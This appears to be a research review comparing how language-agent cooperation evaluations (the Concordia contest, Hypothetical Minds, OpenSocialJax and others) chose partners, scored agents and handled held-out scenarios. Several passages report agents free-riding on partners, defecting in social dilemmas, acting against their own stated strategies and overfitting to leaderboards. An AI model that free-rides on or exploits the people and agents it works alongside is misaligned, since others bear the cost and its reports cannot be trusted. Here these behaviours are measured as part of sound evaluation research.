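The share favours striking every time, even when the strike is hopeless. The return favours it only in the middle row, where the focal worker's decision tips the balance. (Talking could change this, since a worker who persuades four bots to strike can earn more than one who quietly goes to work.)

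The organizers argue that returns can serve as a proxy for cooperation because they built the scenarios so that agents had to cooperate to do well. But they also included some deliberately uncooperative bots, and they acknowledge that the tests offered chances to exploit irrational behaviour. A high return could therefore come from skilful cooperation, free-riding or sensibly giving up on unwilling partners. Scoring the share of cooperators would have made it harder to win at the bots' expense, as agents had in 2023, but it would also have rewarded futile attempts to cooperate.

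### The results

The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts. Twenty-five teams entered a final agent. The average normalized score was 0.426. In one scenario the average approached 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5.

Theoretical limits are more stable reference points than the scores of Melting Pot's exploiters, but a stubborn partner may make the theoretical maximum impossible for any agent to reach.

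Comparing the submissions with the baseline, called the rational agent, is more informative. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, 15 submissions did better than the best baseline. Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences in scenario difficulty and found only five agents clearly above the rational agent. The two counts are compatible because most of the 15 agents' leads were too small to distinguish from chance.

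As in 2023, the ranking probably reflected the contestants' engineering as well as their ideas about cooperation. Among the twenty teams that answered a survey, self-reported programming skill correlated strongly with a better final rank (magnitude 0.81), while experience with language models was associated with a somewhat worse rank. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a small group's self-assessments.

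Smith and colleagues' results tables show that the final round consisted of the five top-ranked submissions and the rational agent, which had finished only 16th. This explains why they refer in some places to five finalists and in others to six. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with taehun_cgcal, an agent that looks for common ground with the other players while considering its own expected profit.

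### How the ranking depended on the method

The organizers ranked the agents by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. An agent's rating rises when it beats another agent and falls when it loses, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, the first-round leader, with 1588 points, should beat the rational agent, with 1477, in

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(1588-1477)/400}} \approx 65\%$$

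of comparisons. Smith and colleagues chose Elo because it is simple and widely used, and because the randomized settings made raw scores hard to compare.

A single rating per agent can't represent agents that beat one another in a cycle, so the researchers recalculated the ranking with methods from voting theory. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive head-to-head results first and ignores any that would complete a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries repeatedly selects an agent, or a mixture of agents, that no remaining rival beats on average.

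The finalists' ranks were as follows, with an equals sign for ties:

| Agent | First round, Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Final round, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

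In the final round, all the methods ranked the same three agents first, second and third. They agreed less in the first round, where only in2ai_megamind was in every method's top three. Under each of the voting methods, a different five agents would have reached the final, and under Ranked Pairs the eventual winner would not have been among them.

The first-round leader came last in the final by Elo and fourth by the voting methods. Its designers built it to choose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, which may have worked better with the organizers' bots than with other finalists. The drop may also be due to chance, since Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings. If the drop is real, it is another case in which the rankings depended on the choice of partners.

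### The evidence on persuasion

The organizers assigned the ability tags while designing the substrates, before any team had submitted an agent, so they couldn't fit the tags to the results. They later estimated that persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Smith and colleagues also estimated separate abilities for individual agents, using the kind of model that Tešić and colleagues had applied to the 2023 entries. The top agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

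The tags overlap too much for these results to be conclusive. Persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling, so its estimated effect is hard to separate from the effects of Haggling's other unusual features, such as having only two to four players and a price to agree on. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination. With eight tags and only five substrates, the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

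The best agents did well in situations where the organizers expected persuasion to matter, but these results don't show that they persuaded anybody. A more direct test would count how often a partner changes its decision after the agent speaks to it.

Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' logs. Common failures included losing track of the task, selfish decisions and behaviour that didn't match the strategy in the agent's code. The model's readings need checking. In one haggling game, a merchant named Maeve said she had paid two coins for each apple, offered them at one and a half, and later came down to one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she was selling at a loss, but the model's summary describes her as adaptable, patient and cooperative.

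### Why agents did worse in the held-out scenarios

Several contestants reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. This seems likely, because teams could submit once a day, watch the leaderboard and adjust their agents.

Some of the drop could have other causes. The leaderboard was volatile, and a team that keeps the best of many noisy scores should expect a lower one next time, even on the same test. Contestants also complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their comparisons.

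Even if unfamiliarity caused the whole drop, the results wouldn't show whether unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar settings were responsible. Suppose an agent scores 0.60 in development and 0.40 in the evaluation. If it would have scored 0.42 with new partners in the old settings and 0.58 with old partners in new settings, the partners caused most of the drop. If those two scores were swapped, the settings did. The contest would produce the same 0.60 and 0.40 in both cases.

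The organizers could separate the two by running the same agents in the missing combinations, with the held-out bots in the public settings and the public bots in the held-out settings. They would also need to keep the number of players constant.

There is a good case for changing everything at once, because an agent in real use will often meet new people in new circumstances. But doing so tests generalization as a whole. It leaves open Melting Pot's narrower question of whether these agents can cope with strangers in an environment they already know.

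The results also come from one small model, Gemma, released in 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures to its limitations, and contestants often found that their agents' actions didn't match their words. A stronger model would probably follow its own plans better, but it might not cooperate more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. We therefore can't predict from Gemma's scores whether current models would do better.

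### What has followed

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest with newer models, although the software has changed since. The contest used version 1.8.9 of Concordia. In the version that Vezhnevets and colleagues described in 2025, designers assemble the game master from interchangeable parts, as they do the agents. Vezhnevets and colleagues list cross-play among the typical features of a simulation built for evaluation. By 2026 researchers were working with version 2.4.0, and the United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a web interface for it that requires no programming.

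The closest recent event is a separate competition held in August 2026, in which agents and people competed in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games (IAB Workshop, *The GLEE Competition*, 2026). These games test some of the same skills as Concordia's substrates, and the human players are a type of unfamiliar partner that the 2024 contest lacked. But the games differ from Concordia's, so the scores can't measure how much language agents have improved since Gemma 2.

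## Other language-agent evaluations: copies, mixed models and designed partners

Other evaluations of language agents kept less of Melting Pot's protocol than the Concordia contest did. How much they kept isn't always obvious, because researchers can use Melting Pot's games without its bots. The evaluations differ in who the other players are, whether the agent's designers knew those partners in advance, whether the agent plays in both the majority and the minority, and whose reward counts.

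### Hypothetical Minds among Melting Pot's bots

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, makes the closest direct use of the bots. It puts an agent built on GPT-4 into 30 Melting Pot 2.0 scenarios across four games: a two-player and an eight-player version of Running with Scissors, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a cooking game. The agent always has one seat, and bots fill the others.

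Instead of training on the substrate, GPT-4 gets a prompt that explains the game's rules and rewards. Software turns the screen into a list of objects and coordinates. GPT-4 chooses where to go and what to pick up, and ordinary pathfinding code works out the steps.

After each encounter in the Scissors and Prisoner's Dilemma games, GPT-4 writes down a hypothesis about the other player, for example that it always plays scissors. It then uses its best hypotheses to predict what the player will do next. Each hypothesis has a value $V$, which starts at 0 and changes with every prediction:

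$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ -1 & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

Once $V$ reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. A new hypothesis needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, which raise $V$ to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single mistake lowers even a value of 1 to 0.4, so the agent soon stops relying on a hypothesis if the bot changes its strategy. Until a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent acts on its latest guess.

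Cross and colleagues compared the agent with three simpler GPT-4 agents and with two reinforcement-learning methods, including DeepMind's published OPRE results. Each language agent played five episodes per scenario. Some of the average rewards were:

| Game and partners | Hypothetical Minds | Best other GPT-4 agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, one bot that always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 0.2 |
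| Scissors, one bot that counters the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| Scissors, seven bots that always play scissors | 32.1 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| Scissors, seven bots, some of which switch from scissors to paper | −2.6 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| Cooking, a skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 21.5 |
| Cooking, a partner that never moves | 426.8 | 398.1 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, a bot that either always cooperates or always defects | 40.6 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
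| Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that reforms when punished | 42.1 | 36.8 | 38.7 |

Hypothetical Minds came first in all nine two-player Scissors scenarios, six of the eight Scissors scenarios with seven opponents, and all three cooking scenarios. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, scored an average of 244.0 with the skilled cook and zero with the cook that never moves. Its agents had learned to do only their part of the job.

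In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OPRE did better in most scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, because GPT-4 often crossed the map for an item when there was one nearby. The language agent frequently worked out its partner's strategy correctly and still earned less. The focal return therefore depends on both how well an agent reads its partners and how efficiently it moves around the map.

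The agent hadn't encountered the bots before, but the agent's designers were already familiar with them. According to Cross and colleagues, the prompts don't reveal which strategy an opponent is playing. But they do include the information that opponents nearly always collect only one type of resource and, in Scissors, that an opponent is an algorithm and may not adapt. These are useful hints about how Melting Pot's designers build bots. A contestant in the Concordia final couldn't have written equally specific hints about the held-out bots.

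The "gullible" Scissors bot also did not work as designed. It is supposed to observe what its opponent collects and choose the counter, so that a clever player can mislead it. Against this agent, it often repeated the same move instead, and the agent won 12.9 points on average without any deception.

### A test in Commons Harvest

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) used Melting Pot mainly to have language agents interact with one another. Three agents, running on GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 choosing the actions, shared an orchard with six apple trees. The researchers told the agents to be cooperative, told them to be selfish or gave them no personality, and ran each version ten times. Their main score was Melting Pot's focal per-capita return.

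The agents with no assigned personality earned the most and the cooperative ones the least. The cooperative agents rarely fired their beam, even when another player was stripping a tree of apples, apparently because the models treated cooperation as not attacking. All versions went for the last apple on a tree about equally often, so the personality instructions hardly affected restraint.

In another test, two language agents played with two bots that harvest greedily and attack, taken from a published Melting Pot scenario. The bots earned more on average, although in half the runs at least one agent earned more than a bot. Melting Pot lets all players act at once, but here the bots made one move for every two by the agents, so the scores aren't comparable with DeepMind's.

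The researchers also told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two then aimed 86% of their successful attacks at Pedro alone. This suggests that the agents could act on knowledge about a partner but had trouble acquiring it, which is the skill a Melting Pot scenario tests.

### Groups made of one model

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied groups without designed partners. Seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the members share it equally. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ tokens to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. Agents can also join an institution whose members may pay to reward or punish one another.

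The paper reports results by model, which implies that one model filled all seven seats. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models built for reasoning cooperate less, though they ran two of these models, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, only once because of their budget.

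These averages describe groups, so they are weak evidence about how one agent treats others. An o1-mini agent is surrounded by copies that contribute little, while a Llama agent is surrounded by copies that contribute nearly everything. In the Llama group, the o1-mini agent might contribute more, or it might free-ride on the others' contributions. Swapping one agent between the groups would show which it does.

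The researchers designed the game as a counterpart to GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language agents take from a common resource instead of adding to one. The researchers write that smaller models in GovSim consistently used up the resource despite good intentions.

### Written strategies and every possible pairing

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), the models write strategies in ordinary language for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma instead of playing it themselves, and GPT-4o turns all of these strategies into programs. For each way of prompting, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. People can inspect the programs before anyone uses them, which isn't possible with a model that decides move by move.

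The strategies mostly play against others written by the same model. In a simulated evolution, a population starts with a chosen mixture of the three attitudes, and players that score well are more likely to replace others. The proportions therefore vary widely, through selection rather than planned majority and minority tests. The researchers also entered the strategies in 200 tournaments with 11 standard strategies written by people, including tit-for-tat. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well, and the aggressive ones did poorly. Willis and colleagues caution that aggression might do better against other opponents.

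*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes different models in the same game. The researchers tested six agents, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as separate agents. Every possible combination of agents, including copies of the same agent, played each of four social dilemmas three times. They argue that games with mixed interests have no independent measure of performance, so researchers can only measure an agent relative to a population.

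They therefore report payoffs for two populations. In the first, all six agents have equal shares. In the second, agents that earn more than average gain a larger share over 1,000 simulated steps. The games come either unmodified or with an arrangement meant to support cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the averages were:

| Arrangement | Equal shares | After selection |
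|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A new partner each round, with a record of that partner's past moves | 0.32 | – |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed each round, even though agents could see how a new partner had behaved. A good result with a fixed partner is therefore weak evidence that agents will cooperate well with a series of strangers.

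The ranking also depended on the population. With contracts, Alibaba's small Qwen model averaged 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 when all agents had equal shares. After selection changed those shares, Claude scored 0.80 and Qwen 0.71. The margins of error are wide, but this is the kind of reversal that weighting Melting Pot's bots differently would produce. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's low initial scores to its sometimes being too generous to defectors, who became rarer as the population changed.

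### OpenSocialJax: five copies, then five models

OpenSocialJax (October 2026) brings language agents back to Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues, again including Melting Pot's Joel Leibo, changed both games so that agents must also discover hidden rules.

In OpenCleanup, waste has five colours and three shades. Players must turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into clean water. Each task needs a particular tool, which a player makes by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Four basic tools give 16 ordered pairs, counting repeats. The software assigns seven cleaning effects to different pairs, so the number of possible rule sets is

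$$16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 12 \times 11 \times 10 = 57{,}657{,}600.$$

In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine what an apple is worth at each stage and how quickly it grows back. There are 60,466,176 rule sets. As in the original game, an eaten apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby.

Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. They can't talk to one another or see one another's scores. The software records what each agent has learned about the rules, and the agent writes its own notes on how to play. At the end of a trial, the agent condenses its notes into a short list for the next one.

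The main test fills all five seats with copies of one model. Guo and colleagues tested eight models on three random seeds per game, each of which fixes a map and a set of rules. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in both games. In OpenHarvest it averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six.

Restraint explains only part of this lead. Claude earned 0.84 points per apple, compared with an average of 0.65 for the others, because it picked 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage. Dividing scores by points per apple shows that each Claude agent picked about 16 apples and each of the others about 14. Claude's orchard lasted longer, but every team of copies eventually picked its orchard bare in every trial.

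In OpenCleanup, the work became less evenly shared over time. To measure this, the researchers calculate the effective number of cleaners,

$$\frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 + s_5^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. Five equal shares give 5. If one agent does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, the result is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. This could be a sensible division of labour, so the researchers also looked at total cleaning. Claude and Google's Gemma 4 kept cleaning at a high level. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two others cleaned less and earned less, which points to free-riding.

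Copies of one model can end up in very different positions. After the second trial of one game, a GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river. Another agent on the same team had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing.

For the mixed arena, Guo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 one seat and filled the other four with Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, rotating the seats between seeds. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning and its share of the work grew, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's return fell far below its return among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any team of copies except Claude's.

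In OpenHarvest, Claude lost its advantage, and its return fell to its partners' level. The partners stripped the trees, and the orchard died about as early as it did in the other models' own teams. Claude still picked apples at the best stage but stopped leaving any to grow back. One of its notes reads, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

The teams of copies test whether a model can sustain cooperation with itself, much like Melting Pot's universalization mode. The arena tests how a model fares when its partners behave differently. Both formats use the same three seeds per game, which keeps the maps and rules fixed, so the difference in Claude's return comes from its partners. The Concordia contest changed settings and partners together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

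Claude's loss in OpenCleanup is harder to interpret. The difference between its return in the arena and its return among copies measures how much it loses by having worse partners, not how much it loses by cleaning. In a separate experiment for a Schelling diagram, a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector in a team of five defectors, because apples don't grow unless somebody cleans. Claude might therefore have earned even less if it had stopped cleaning. Running the arena again with Claude told not to clean would settle whether cleaning lowered its return.

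The arena has only three episodes per game, and the five trials within each episode aren't independent because the agents carry their notes forward. It also has no intermediate mixtures, such as three Claude agents with two others, which might show how many restrained agents it takes to save an orchard.

### How much of the protocol each evaluation kept

| Evaluation | Who fills the other seats | Withheld from the agent's designers? | Majority and minority varied? | Whose reward counts |
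|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia contest | Bots and copies; other entries in the final | Yes, in the held-out scenarios | Yes | The focal agents' |
| Cross and colleagues | One or seven Melting Pot bots | No | No, always a single focal seat | The focal agent's |
| Mosquera and colleagues, main tests | Copies | No | No | The average of all agents |
| Mosquera and colleagues, bot test | One copy and two Melting Pot bots | No | No, always two of each | Agents' and bots' averages, reported separately |
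| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Apparently six copies | No | No | The average of all agents |
| Willis and colleagues | Strategies by the same model; in one test, 11 by people | No | Only through simulated evolution | Each strategy's own |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Every combination of six agents | No, they are public models | In the three-player game, and by changing the population's shares | Each agent's own |
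| Guo and colleagues, main test | Four copies | No | No | The average of all agents |
| Guo and colleagues, arena | Four other models | No, they are public models | No, always one seat per model | Each model's own |

Only the Concordia contest gets a "yes" on both middle questions, but in several rows a "no" is a mild criticism. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, gave every model the same kind of instructions and didn't tune an agent to beat particular partners, so they had less reason to keep the partners secret.

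### What "held out" means for a pretrained model

A reinforcement-learning agent that starts from random behaviour has no information about a bot that researchers keep out of its training, but a language model's training text may describe that bot. A partner can therefore be new to the agent's designers, new to the model as an opponent, or absent from the model's training text, and a partner that is new in one of these senses isn't necessarily new in the others.

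The clearest example is a tit-for-tat bot, which may be a new opponent for a language model but is hardly an unfamiliar one. Tit-for-tat has been famous since Axelrod's tournaments, and Willis and colleagues found that most of the cooperative and neutral strategies the models produced broadly followed it. When they disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance as a negotiation over trade protocols, the models still produced strategies from game theory and appeared to recognise the structure.

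Cross and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, so its training text could have included the 2022 Melting Pot report. The report describes what each of Melting Pot's bots does and often how to beat it, and Cross and colleagues reprint many of these descriptions. Their prompt also names both Melting Pot and the game. They followed Melting Pot's rule against training in the test scenarios, but the model may still have learned from the report how to beat the bots.

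The scores suggest that Hypothetical Minds didn't do well only by recalling what GPT-4 had read. The simplest GPT-4 agent used the same model but earned only 14.3 points against the bot that always plays rock, compared with 50.5 for Hypothetical Minds. Memory may still have helped, but if it were enough to win, both agents should have done well.

Tewolde and colleagues found something similar across games. Their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers think this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text. In the less familiar traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense. Three of the six agents often undercut their partner in the first round of this game, even when they would play the same partner again.

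General knowledge of this kind needn't disqualify a result. People also know about reciprocity before they meet a stranger, and recognising that a partner is reciprocating is a social skill. But if an agent already knows the answer to a particular scenario, its score no longer predicts how it will do with a partner that nobody has described.

Evaluators can test for this by changing a published bot so that the published advice is wrong. For example, one Scissors bot sometimes switches after two encounters to a move that beats the obvious counter. A new version could switch to a different move after four encounters. An agent that watches its opponent should do about as well as before, while one that relies on the advice should do worse.

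Hidden rules, as in OpenSocialJax, keep a model from relying on memorised answers about the environment, since no text can list the tool recipes for a newly generated game. The social problem is still not new, because the prompt for OpenCleanup calls the game Clean Up and explains that cleaning helps everyone while only eating earns points. A private server like the one for the human-like Hanabi partners would also keep models from memorising how the partners play, provided that nobody publishes detailed accounts of it.

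### Why evaluators use copies

Cost is one limit on how many different partners a language agent can be tested with. An OpenSocialJax episode can take $5 \times 5 \times 400 = 10{,}000$ model queries. Eight models can form eight teams of five copies, or 792 teams of five if models can mix, ignoring who sits where. One episode per team would take up to 80,000 queries with copies and 7.9 million with mixing. Even with designed bots, which cost little to run, the agent under test is still expensive. Cross and colleagues put the cost of Hypothetical Minds at about $10 per 1,000-step episode of two-player Scissors. At that rate, five episodes in each of 30 scenarios would cost roughly $1,500.

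Testing a model with copies of itself also means researchers don't have to choose partners or argue about how to weight them. They can give a new model the same test years later, whereas repeating an arena requires the original partners. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that companies may change or withdraw the models used in their study.

Some researchers study the group itself. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wanted to know whether a society of language agents would develop institutions as human groups do. Adding a few designed free riders would have answered a different question. In their experiments, the successful groups relied mainly on rewards, while people had mostly used punishment.

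Some real groups of agents consist of copies of one model. A company that runs all its purchasing agents on one model needs to know whether they will interfere with one another, just as Waymo needed to know what its whole fleet would do in a power cut. If the agents also negotiate with suppliers' agents, the company needs to test them with unfamiliar agents too. Claude's results in OpenHarvest show how much a model's score among copies of itself can overstate its score in a group with other models.

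Agents that use the same model can behave differently, even within one company. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in practically every round, while its aggressive strategies cooperated with the cooperative ones only 26% of the time. If two departments give the same model different instructions, their agents may therefore be unfamiliar partners to each other.
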